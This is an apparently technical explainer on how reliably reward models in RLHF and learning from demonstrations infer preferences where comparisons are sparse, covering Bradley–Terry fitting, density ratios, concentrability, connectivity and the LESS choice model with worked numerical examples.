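# How reliable inferred preferences are where training data are sparse

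## Why inferred preferences are less reliable where data are thin

Preference inference means using people's choices to estimate what they want. Psychologists and economists have built models to do this for about a century, and designers of recommender systems rely on them too. Its best-known use today is in training the language models behind chat assistants, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question, records which answer they prefer, and uses those choices to fit a function that scores answers, called a reward model. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

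A reward model gives a score to any answer, including kinds of answer that few or no people have judged. Judgements largely determine the score when they are plentiful, but when they are scarce, it depends on a handful of labels and the assumptions built into the fitting method. Readers can't tell from the score alone how many judgements it is based on.

### From comparisons to scores

Preferences are inferred from comparisons, each of which records one person's judgement that option y is better than option y' in context x. For a chat assistant, the context is the user's question and the options are two candidate answers. Developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

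To get from comparisons to scores, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every option has a score r(x,y), and that only the gap between two scores affects the choice:

P(y preferred to y' in context x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Its inverse turns a probability back into a gap, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If people choose y three times as often as y', the gap is ln 3.

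Nobody observes the scores directly, so they must be estimated from the recorded choices. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes maximum likelihood as the most common way to do this in RLHF. This method picks the score function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the one that maximises the sum of log σ(score of the chosen option − score of the rejected option) over all comparisons. The simplest score function is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fitting this function is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

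Real reward models are closer to this than one might expect. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that returns a single number. That layer is also a weighted sum, but over thousands of features that the network computes itself (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model).

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that the constant can vary from one question to the next, so an answer that scores 5 on one question isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another. The same limitation is more harmful when no two compared answers differ in some feature. Every weight on that feature then fits the data equally well, and the resulting weight depends on the starting values and the fitting software.

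Some methods learn from demonstrations instead. A person drives the car or writes the answer, and the method looks for a reward under which that behaviour would have been a good choice. These methods commonly assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to e raised to its utility. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that with only two options this rule is the Bradley–Terry model used for comparisons. A demonstration then counts as one choice from the very large set of things the person could have done. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that many different rewards explain the same demonstrations, that good demonstrations are hard to come by, and that people often do not behave as they would like a machine to behave.

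### Two features, 404 comparisons

Suppose, as an invented example, that answers differ only in how detailed they are (A) and how strongly they urge the user to see a professional (B). An answer's score is w_A × A + w_B × B. In 400 comparisons, the two answers differed by one unit of A and were equal in B, and people chose the more detailed answer 240 times. In 4 comparisons, the answers differed by one unit of B and were equal in A, and people chose the more cautious answer 3 times.

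Each comparison varies only one feature, so we can calculate the two weights separately. The odds for detail are 240 to 160, or 1.5, so w_A = ln(1.5) = 0.41. The odds for caution are 3 to 1, so w_B = ln(3) = 1.10.

| Feature | Comparisons | Chose the answer with more of it | Fitted weight | Weight if one of those choices had gone the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (detail) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 0.41 | 0.40 |
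| B (urging the user to see a professional) | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1.10 | 0 |

So the fitted model puts caution far above detail, on the strength of four labels. The last column shows how little holds the second weight in place. One different click would have removed it altogether, while one different click among the 400 hardly moves the first. Pure chance could easily have produced the result for B: if people were completely indifferent to caution, three or more of four would still choose the cautious answer 5 times in 16. For 240 or more out of 400, the corresponding chance is below one in ten thousand. (Standard errors put this more systematically.)

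If one answer has one more unit of caution and one less of detail than another, the gap between them is 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69, so the model predicts that two people in three will prefer the more cautious answer. Nobody in the data faced that choice. The prediction comes from four labels and the assumption that the effects of the two features add up. Zhao describes a similar case, in which a rater picks a cautious medical answer over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, so a reward model has to infer both from many such labels. Zhao concludes that this inference is underdetermined away from the cases the labels cover.

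If all four people had picked the cautious answer, maximum likelihood would have given no finite estimate, because a larger w_B always makes that result more probable. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a similar case, with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. Whichever option wins that single comparison, the estimated gap between the first and third is infinite. With probability 0.27 the third option wins and is ranked first, even though its true score is 0.

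A bigger dataset helps if the mix of comparisons stays the same, because the rare pair appears more often and the estimates converge on the true scores. But Zhu and colleagues also construct a deliberately difficult case in which the rare pair's share shrinks as the dataset grows, so that people compare it about once regardless of the total number of comparisons. They use this case to represent models with about as many dimensions as data points, where new data keep introducing new rare cases. Developers generally stop training after a single pass through the data because, as Zhu and colleagues recall from earlier work, a reward model's performance on held-out comparisons can get worse after that. Stopping there keeps the scores from growing without limit, but it also makes the size of a score in a rarely compared region depend partly on when training stopped.

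### What "thin" means

Whether four comparisons are too few depends on how the scores will be used. The target distribution is the set of cases in which someone will use the inferred preferences, together with how often each case occurs. The weak estimate of w_B does no harm if the assistant in the example only chooses between equally cautious answers, but w_B may be the most important number if a health service adopts the assistant.

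The support of the data is the set of cases that the collection process could have produced, and density is how often it produces each of them. In the example, one-unit differences in caution lie within the support, at a density of about 1%. Answers that differ in both features at once, or by five units of caution, lie outside it. Collecting more data of the same kind will eventually fix low density, but it will never reach a case outside the support. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the score function is flexible enough and data are unlimited, fitting recovers the true choice probabilities for almost every pair that the collection process compares. The guarantee does not cover pairs that the process never compares.

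A thin region is a group of cases about which the data contain few or no informative comparisons, whether they lie just inside the support or outside it. Papers often call this low support. Coverage is a broader term for how well the comparisons determine the score differences that matter on the target distribution. Pukdee and colleagues measure it with a ratio they call connectivity. Coverage depends on more than the number of comparisons, since the 400 comparisons on detail contribute nothing to the estimate for caution. Scores in a thin region can still be accurate. If people's preferences for detail and caution really do add up, good estimates of the two weights would carry over to answers that differ in both, but the available comparisons cannot confirm that the preferences add up.

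### Too little data, or people who disagree

The model predicts a 60% chance that a person will choose the more detailed answer and a 75% chance that a person will choose the more cautious one. The second prediction is less reliable, even though it is further from 50%, because it is based on a hundredth as much data. A Bradley–Terry probability estimates how often people choose one answer over another, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty in that estimate.

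Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would reduce. There is a lot of it about w_B and very little about w_A. Yet 160 of the 400 choices on detail went against the majority, and collecting another 4,000 would presumably leave the split near 60 to 40. The remaining uncertainty is disagreement or noise in the judgements themselves. Such splits are common. Kaufmann and colleagues report two older studies with language models. In one, from 2020, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons between summaries. In the other, from 2022, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, even after a screening that favoured those who shared the researchers' judgements. Random choices would give 50% agreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some of the reasons for disagreement, including annotators' instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and notes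 that two reasonable annotators may simply disagree.

The 60% figure could arise because everyone leans slightly towards detail and wavers, or because six people in ten always want detail and the other four always want brevity. The standard model assumes, as Liu and colleagues stress, that all annotators share one preference mechanism, and it returns w_A = 0.41 in both cases. We could tell the two cases apart by asking the same people repeatedly, but not by collecting more answers from anonymous strangers. If there are two camps, somebody must decide what the score should represent, such as the average or each group separately. Four labels on caution are too few to tell whether annotators disagree enough to matter.

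### What optimisation does to thin estimates

Developers usually fit a reward model so they can use it to train a language model. In the standard pipeline, they first train the language model on human-written example answers, then fit the reward model to comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher. The language model is called the policy, and the version that reinforcement learning starts from, usually the one trained on example answers, is called the reference policy.

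The last stage, training the policy against the scores, makes errors worse where data are thin. With few labels, scores can be far too high or far too low, and training favours the answers whose scores are too high. If the example had twenty more features that people do not care about, each with four comparisons, about six would get a weight of 1.10 or more by chance alone. That is well above the weight on detail, which people demonstrably like, so the policy would raise its score more by adding those six features than by giving more detail. Another six or so would get a weight of −1.10 or below, and the policy would learn to remove them. The new policy also produces answers that were rare or absent when people made the comparisons, so it relies more and more on scores that hardly any labels support. Ordinary accuracy checks can miss all of this. If the test comparisons have the same mix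 as the original 404, only one in 101 involves caution, so even a w_B with the wrong sign would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, cites a 2025 result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is how far the outcome falls short of the best available.

Developers therefore add a KL penalty. It subtracts from the average score a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy's. The penalty keeps the policy near answers that the reference policy would plausibly have given, and if the comparisons came from similar answers, this also keeps it near the data. But the penalty does not depend on how many labels support a score. The policy that maximizes the penalized score multiplies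 the reference policy's odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β = 1, one extra unit of detail multiplies an answer's odds by 1.5 and one extra unit of caution multiplies them by 3. With β = 0.1, the factors are about 58 and 59,000. If people are actually indifferent to caution, the factor for caution is entirely error, and it results from a single surplus label.

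## Measuring how well the data cover the cases that matter

Developers can't measure coverage until they specify the target distribution, meaning the cases in which they will use the scores. They usually know their comparisons well, but often they have never specified those cases.

For a chat assistant, the target distribution consists of the questions that users will ask and the answers that the reward model must score. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) defines a policy's quality as its average true reward over a target distribution of questions, which may differ greatly from the questions in the preference data. The answers change as training proceeds, so the paper treats the gap between the data and the initial model separately from the gap between the data and the trained model. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers faces both gaps.

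In the running example, suppose a software help desk and a health service adopt the same assistant. Help-desk answers vary in detail but rarely in caution, while the health service's answers vary in both. A workable way to specify a target is to collect a few hundred real questions and several answers to each from the model that will be used. If that model doesn't exist yet, answers from a few plausible versions of it are a reasonable substitute.

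### Density ratios

The simplest measure is the density ratio, which is a case's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability in the data. Suppose half the comparisons that matter to the health service are about caution and half are about detail. Only 4 of the 404 recorded comparisons are about caution, so the density ratio for caution is 0.5 ÷ (4/404) = 50.5. The other 400 are about detail, so the ratio for detail is 0.5 ÷ (400/404) = 0.505.

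Statisticians use these ratios as weights. To estimate an average over the target, they multiply each case in the data by its ratio and then take the average, so each caution label counts a hundred times as much as each detail label. The estimate is right on average but noisy. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, indicates how much noise there is. Here it is about 16, so for the health service's purposes the 404 comparisons are about as informative as 16 equally weighted ones.

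The ratio is infinite for any target case outside the support of the data. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the same problem across several sciences, distinguishes this missing overlap from thin overlap, where the ratio is finite for each case but has no upper limit. Estimates can still converge under thin overlap, though perhaps slowly. Where overlap is missing, the data only narrow the answer to a range, whose width depends on assumptions about the missing cases.

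Density ratios get enormous for language models because an answer is a long sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same answer is the product of their token ratios. If a new policy makes each token of a 200-token answer just 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.1^200, or about 190 million, times as likely. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. If the ratio at each of H steps can be as high as C, their error bound for a weighted estimate from n sequences grows with √(C^H/n). The bound stays manageable only if C exceeds 1 by no more than roughly 1/H, so the new policy must be very close to the one that produced the data.

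But Jiang and Xie also show that a density ratio can be large even when the data are sufficient. In their example, a process has one state and two actions, and a uniformly random policy collected the data. A moderately large dataset shows how good both actions are, which is enough to evaluate any policy. Yet a policy that always takes the same action has a density ratio of 2^H over H steps. The ratio does not reflect what a model can generalize from one case to another, so two answers that differ by a comma count as separate cases. In the running example, a pair that differs in both detail and caution lies outside the support of the data, so its density ratio is infinite, even though the additive model can score it from the two weights alone.

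### Concentrability

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure that does take the model into account. Let r* be the true reward and r any score function that the model could represent. The error that r makes about the gap between two answers is

e_r(x, y, y') = [r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y')].

For questions and answers, their concentrability coefficient is then

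C = max{0, sup over r of E_target[e_r] / √(E_data[e_r²])}.

The denominator is the typical size of the error on the pairs that people compared. In the numerator, y comes from the target policy, whose quality we want to match, and y' comes from a fixed baseline. The formula needs a baseline because comparisons show only differences between scores. Zhan and colleagues call the baseline a reference policy, but it needn't be the model that training starts from. They recommend the distribution that produced one of the two options in each recorded pair. The supremum selects the score function that most underrates the target policy for a given error on the data. The outer maximum keeps the coefficient from going below zero.

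In the running example, an error about a gap is the error in w_A times the difference in detail, plus the error in w_B times the difference in caution. The coefficients follow from the proportions of the two kinds of comparison:

| What the target policy adds to the baseline's answers | Concentrability |
|---|---|
| One unit of detail | √(404/400) = 1.005 |
| One unit of caution | √(404/4) = 10.05 |
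| One unit of each | √(404/400 + 404/4) = 10.1 |

So a fitted model whose errors on the recorded pairs are typically 0.1 could be wrong by 1 about an extra unit of caution. These errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a coefficient of 10 takes about a hundred times as many. The combination in the last row had an infinite density ratio, but under the additive assumption its coefficient is 10.1, hardly worse than for caution alone. If that assumption is false, the 10.1 is wrong too.

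This is a single-policy measure because it concerns one target policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the largest density ratio between the best policy's behaviour and the data, which is close to 1 when the data come from something like an expert. Older theory often assumed all-policy coverage, with one bound that holds for every policy. This is a much stronger requirement because the data must cover nearly everything. In the example, the data give excellent single-policy coverage of an assistant that adds detail, but all-policy coverage fails if the policies include one that adds a lot of caution.

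Single-policy coverage is enough only for methods that penalize options with little data. Rashidinejad and Tian show how other methods can fail, using cases with three options. The best option makes up more than half of the data, and a poor option appears in a single comparison and wins it by luck. Several standard training methods then settle on a clearly worse policy with a probability of at least about 10%, however large the dataset is.

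*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best policy's coverage can't be computed exactly from the data, because the best policy is unknown. Analysts instead use substitutes such as estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes. They can also calculate the coefficient for a policy they already have. In a linear model with unrestricted weights, the unknown r* drops out of this calculation, as it did in the table.

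Theorists also disagree about whether data must cover whole answers or only the steps within them. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that learning from preferences is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step. Covering each step is not enough in their setting, because people judge complete sequences. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, need only step-level coverage, but they assume that the true reward is the sum of the rewards for each step and that one fixed policy generated the data. A sum seems a poor fit for written answers, because one sentence can undo the value of another.

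### Connectivity

Connectivity, which Pukdee and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs neither the true reward nor a named best policy. Its definition is

λ = inf over f, g of E_data[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_target(f − g).

f and g are any two score functions that the model could represent, and Δf is the gap between the scores f gives to a compared pair. The numerator measures how much f and g disagree about the pairs in the data. The denominator measures how much they disagree about the target's answers, by taking the variance of f − g across the answers to each question and averaging it over questions. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two functions. If it is close to zero, some pair of functions agrees almost perfectly on the compared pairs but ranks the target's answers differently. The formula doesn't use labels, so a developer can calculate connectivity before paying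 anyone for a judgement.

For linear rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_target^(−1/2) Σ_data Σ_target^(−1/2), where Σ_data is the average outer product of each feature difference with itself and Σ_target is the covariance of the features across the target's answers. This eigenvalue is the smallest ratio of the data's spread to the target's spread in any direction in which the target's answers vary. In the running example, Σ_data has 400/404 and 4/404 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the health service's answers vary independently in detail and caution with a variance of one, connectivity is 4/404 = 0.0099. If the help desk's answers vary only in detail, it is 400/404 = 0.99. The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue identifies the combination of features that the data cover worst, which for the health service is caution alone.

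The inverse of 0.0099 is 101, the square of the concentrability for one unit of caution. Both measures reflect the same weakness. Connectivity depends on the worst direction in which the target varies at all, so it is conceptually closer to all-policy coverage.

When each answer has its own score and no features link it to others, connectivity can be computed from a graph whose nodes are the answers. Each edge's weight is the share of all comparisons that are between its two answers. With m answers and a uniform target, connectivity is m times the graph's Fiedler value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. The Fiedler value is zero when the graph is disconnected and small when only a small share of the comparisons connects one part of the graph to the rest. The three-option case of Zhu and colleagues, with 1,000 comparisons of one pair and one of another, has a connectivity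 of about 0.0045. Splitting the same comparisons evenly between the two pairs would raise it to 1.5.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove an error bound. If the true score function is among those the model can represent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the mean squared error of the gaps on the target is at most a constant times

(1/λ) × (1/c_B) × (complexity + M_B √(ln(2/δ)/n)).

Here n is the number of comparisons, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model. M_B and c_B depend on B, the largest score that the model can give. Moving from the help desk to the health service multiplies the bound by 100. The factor c_B equals σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), so if scores can reach 5, 1/c_B alone is about 22,000. The bound is an upper limit, and often a very high one, and is therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for predicting an error. A more general version covers the case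 where the model cannot represent the true score function. The misspecification error is then divided by λ too, so poor connectivity can magnify a wrong assumption as well as noise.

Connectivity depends on the mix of comparisons, not their number, so 4,000 comparisons on caution out of 404,000 would also give 0.0099, although the estimate of w_B would be far better. Connectivity can also only fall or stay the same as the model becomes more flexible. Suppose that the model in the example also has a weight for the product A × B, and that whichever feature a comparison held equal was at zero in both answers. The product is then the same in both answers of every comparison, and connectivity drops to 0. Pukdee and colleagues suggest calculating connectivity for a linear model as a first check. If it is low, it will be at least as low for any richer model that includes the linear one, but a high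 result may not carry over to the richer model.

### Experiments with a known true reward

To test whether connectivity predicts accuracy, Pukdee and colleagues built an artificial problem in which they knew every true score. They used 16 random items as both contexts and options, and defined the true score of each pairing with a small neural network. They then trained a network of the same design on simulated comparisons and measured how often it ordered two options correctly.

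In one experiment they varied how they drew the rejected option, from easy negatives, which had very low true scores, to hard negatives, which had high ones. Connectivity was 3.3 when they drew rejected options uniformly, peaked at about 4.0 with slightly easy negatives, and fell to 0.03 at the easy extreme and 0.006 at the hard extreme. Values above 1 mean that the data show more disagreement than the target does. A likely reason for the drop is that extreme sampling draws the same few options repeatedly and leaves the rest almost uncompared.

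Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy did not always rise with connectivity, and high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This fits the definition, because connectivity describes the two functions that are hardest to tell apart, and the true reward may have nothing to do with either. Connectivity also does not measure the true margins, which are the gaps between the options' true scores. An estimate that is off by 0.2 may put two options in the wrong order if the true gap is 0.1, but not if it is 1. When Pukdee and colleagues widened the smallest margins without changing the order of the options, accuracy rose markedly when there were few comparisons, and the advantage shrank as the data grew.

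They also tried choosing the rejected options to maximise connectivity. This raised connectivity at every scale of the true reward but improved accuracy only when the margins were large. With small margins, the labels were too close to random for better-chosen pairs to help. The method isn't ready for real data because it relies on the true scores, which a developer is trying to learn.

Estimating connectivity for a neural network is also less exact than the eigenvalue calculation. Pukdee and colleagues trained two networks to minimize the ratio, but such a search can miss the minimum, so the true connectivity may be lower than reported. Repeated estimates varied by at most about 10% in the moderate range. At the easy extreme the relative variation was 96%, but the values there were too small to be mistaken for good coverage.

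### Four real datasets

In the same paper, Pukdee and colleagues took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of real preferences. For each dataset, they fitted a linear reward to the features that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, computes for each answer. They tested all four rewards on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, which consists of general instructions. Of the other three, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF put more weight on safety, and SHP draws on votes by Reddit users.

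| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but still beats both safety datasets, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its better connectivity. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but beats it, which they attribute to its larger margins. Both explanations are plausible, but two factors could explain almost any ranking of four datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and scores slightly higher, though the difference is too small to be conclusive given the noise between runs. The datasets also differ in who judged the answers, how noisy the judgements were and which models wrote the answers, so the table can't isolate the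 effect of coverage. A cleaner test would change only the mix of comparisons within one dataset.

Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, labeled the test set, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model. The margins come from each fitted reward, since nobody knows the true margins.

For a test like this, Pukdee and colleagues use a version of the connectivity measure that equals 1 when the training and test comparisons have the same distribution. UltraFeedback tested on UltraFeedback should therefore score near 1, but the reported value is about 0.0009. Sampling noise may explain part of the difference, since 10,000 pairs must cover thousands of feature dimensions and the smallest eigenvalue is affected most. Whatever the cause, the connectivity column is safer to read as a rough ranking than as four measurements on a meaningful scale.

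### Whether language-model training meets these assumptions

Coverage theorems guarantee little unless the relevant coefficient is moderate. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected some evidence on its size. They cite a training run, reported by Bai and colleagues (2022), in which the average density ratio between the trained and the initial model rose above e^25, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's chat models on 15,000 prompts, treating Gemma-7B-it as the source of the data and Gemma-2B-it as the model to train. A KL divergence is an average log ratio, so a typical answer's probability under one model was around 10^198 times its probability under the other.

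Even fairly similar models can produce figures this large, because e^25 over a 250-token answer is a factor of about 1.1 per token. Ye and colleagues conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic settings and that developers are unlikely to learn the best policy from a fixed dataset. They therefore argue for collecting new comparisons during training.

These measurements come from models that are small or old by today's standards. Longer answers would raise the ratios further unless the shift per token has become smaller. Recent theory still uses the ratio. Ren and Xie adopt it for simplicity, but note that it can be replaced by a measure that depends on the class of functions. The connectivity figures from the four datasets are newer, but for the reason just given, they can't be used to determine how large the coefficient is.

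For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, developers can estimate a coverage coefficient by sampling from the base model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the smallest coverage coefficient among policies that always answer correctly is the average, over questions, of one divided by the base model's probability of a correct answer. Questions that the base model rarely answers correctly dominate this average. If the model is right half the time on nine questions and once in a thousand tries on a tenth, the coefficient is about 102, and the tenth question contributes 100 of that. The coefficient measures how well the base model's own answers cover the correct ones, so it applies to preference data only if the compared answers came from that model.

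The coefficient can be modest even when density ratios are huge. Zhan and colleagues show that a density ratio over whole sequences gives an upper bound on their coefficient, and in the running example the ratio was infinite while the coefficient was 10.1. The ratios from real training runs show that a guarantee based on density ratios alone would be too loose to be useful. Whether the reward model is wrong about the new answers depends on how much of what it learned from the old ones carries over.

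## Specifying the options people were choosing among

What we can infer from a choice depends on what the person turned down. A comparison records both options, but a demonstration records only what the person did, so the developer has to assume what other options were in the "choice set", the set of available options. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use choice sets to interpret many kinds of behaviour, such as switching off a robot, which they treat as a choice over doing nothing. They warn that when nobody observes the real choice set, the assumed one may be wrong, which may make the inferred reward less accurate. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't fix this, because the developer interprets each one using the same wrong assumption.

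### Why near-copies distort the inference

Most methods that learn from demonstrations use the exponential rule mentioned earlier, known as the Boltzmann rule. In full, it gives option ξ the probability

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Σ e^(βR(ξ')),

where R is the reward and the sum runs over every option ξ' in the choice set. The coefficient β measures how reliably people pick the best option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the best. For continuous options, such as paths through a room, an integral replaces the sum.

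Adding an option to the denominator lowers the predicted probability of all the others, even if the new option is nearly identical to an existing one. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) gives the example of two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicts that people will go left half the time. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers that share to a quarter, although people have no new reason to avoid the left. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this problem with duplicates in 1960. It is hard to avoid with paths because they vary continuously, and some have many close neighbours while others, such as a path through a narrow gap, have few.

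When we infer rewards from behaviour, the same flaw gives some demonstrations too much weight and others too little. If a demonstrated path has many similar alternatives, the denominator includes many options that are about as good, so the demonstration looks improbable even under the true reward and the model learns little from it. If the path has few similar alternatives, the model learns too much from it. The error depends on how densely packed the person's options were, which is separate from how densely the data cover the target distribution, so a developer can have plenty of demonstrations and still weight them wrongly.

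### The LESS model

Bobu and colleagues propose a correction that they call LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". They start from Luce's choice axiom, a principle of mathematical psychology. According to the axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. It follows that

P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o'),

where v(o) is the desirability of option o. Setting v(o) = e^(R(o)) gives the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

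They then borrow the attribute rule, which Gul and colleagues had introduced in economics. It describes a person who first picks an attribute and then picks an option that has it:

P(o) = Σ_x [w(x) / Σ w(x')] × [s(x,o) / Σ s(x,o')].

The outer sum runs over the attributes of option o. The desirability of attribute x is w(x), and s(x,o) is usually 1 if the option has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. If "green" is the only attribute that matters about three cars, the cars share the probability of choosing green.

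Bobu and colleagues treat a path's whole list of features, φ(ξ), as its single attribute, with desirability e^(R(ξ)). Paths with identical features then share the probability of one option. In the example, the left-hand path keeps its probability of one half, and the three right-hand paths get one sixth each.

Real paths rarely have exactly the same features, so the next step replaces the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity, the Gaussian kernel

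s(ξ,ξ') = (1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ')‖² / (2σ²)).

The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two paths can be and still count as similar. Adding up a path's similarity to every option gives an estimate of the density of options around it, and LESS divides by that density:

P(ξ) ∝ e^(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ,ξ') dξ'.

Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth σ that makes a sample of paths most probable under the density estimate. They do this by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the paths' total similarities. As written, their formula includes each path's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. The best bandwidth would then be zero, each path would be similar only to itself, and LESS would reduce to the Boltzmann rule. Statisticians commonly avoid this problem by leaving each path out of its own total.

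### Testing the model on people

A model of choice is hard to test when the true rewards are unknown. Bobu and colleagues addressed this problem with a control group. That group saw a good path on the left, a good path on the right, and a bad path through the obstacle as an attention check. Another group saw the same paths plus two more on the right. They recruited 80 people online and excluded 3 who failed the check.

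In the control group, 47.5% chose the left. Given that preference, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% will choose it when there are three paths on the right, while LESS predicts 47.5%. The observed share, 41% of 37 people, differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (χ² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4). Testing all the paths separately led to the same conclusions, with χ² = 9.72 for Boltzmann (p < 0.05) and 5.76 for LESS (p = 0.12). The fit for LESS was worse in this second test because people favoured one of the three right-hand paths, while both models predicted equal shares for them.

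These tests treat the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for noise in both groups, which the paper doesn't do, raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08. LESS's prediction is still much closer to the data, but the study is too small to show which model is right.

The same 41% implies opposite preferences depending on whether the three right-hand paths count as three options or one. Bobu and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from the Boltzmann rule if the three paths are equally good. If they count as three options, the left-hand path's reward minus that of a right-hand path is ln(3 × 0.41/0.59) = +0.73, so people seem to prefer the left. If they count as one, the difference is ln(0.41/0.59) = −0.36, so people seem to prefer the right. The control group implies −0.10, which is closer to the corrected figure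 of −0.36 but too noisy to establish the sign.

The bandwidth determines where the answer falls between these two figures. Let k be the similarity between any two right-hand paths, as a fraction of a path's similarity to itself, and suppose the left-hand path resembles none of them. The density is then 1 for the left-hand path and 1 + 2k for each right-hand path.

| Similarity k | Predicted share for the left if all paths are equally good | Left-minus-right reward inferred from 41% |
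|---|---|---|
| 0 (Boltzmann) | 25% | +0.73 |
| 0.25 | 33% | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | 40% | +0.04 |
| 0.75 | 45% | −0.18 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 50% | −0.36 |

The sign changes at k = 0.54, when the right-hand paths are about 1.1 bandwidths apart. The user study doesn't help in choosing a bandwidth, because Bobu and colleagues assigned densities of 1 and 3, as if the right-hand paths were exact copies.

### Simulated demonstrations and a robot arm

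To test whether the choice of model affects the inferred reward, Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrations in a small grid with two objects. Using eight true rewards and 150 random seeds, they generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and 1,200 from the Boltzmann rule, then inferred the reward from every set with both models. Each model gave the true reward a higher probability when it had also generated the demonstrations (F(1, 1199) = 965.06, p < 0.001). This shows how much the inference depends on having the right model of people, but the evidence that LESS is the right one still comes from the user study.

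The similarity measure also depends on the choice of features. In another simulation, demonstrators judged the similarity of paths partly by their average position, but the inference model had no position features. LESS still recovered the reward better than the Boltzmann rule (p < 0.001). Bobu and colleagues caution that if a missing feature made all the options look different to people, even a demonstrator who followed LESS would behave almost as the Boltzmann rule predicts, and the correction for similarity could then do harm.

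Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug. The tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from the person's body. Nobody can list every path such an arm could take, so the denominator has to use a sample of paths, and the inferred reward may depend on which paths the sample includes. For each sample size from 10 to 1,000, they drew ten samples and measured how much the ten inferred rewards differed.

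With one demonstration at a time in the laptop task, LESS gave significantly more consistent results than the Boltzmann rule for samples of 10, 30 and 100 paths, but there was no significant difference at 300 and 1,000. The table task showed a similar advantage, but in the task about the person's body the models differed significantly only at 1,000 paths. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. They attribute this to a few demonstrations in sparse areas dominating its inference every time. Such consistency may have little to do with accuracy, which they couldn't check because they didn't know the true rewards. For a developer with one or two demonstrations of a task, though, the single-demonstration results are the relevant ones, and they mostly favour LESS.

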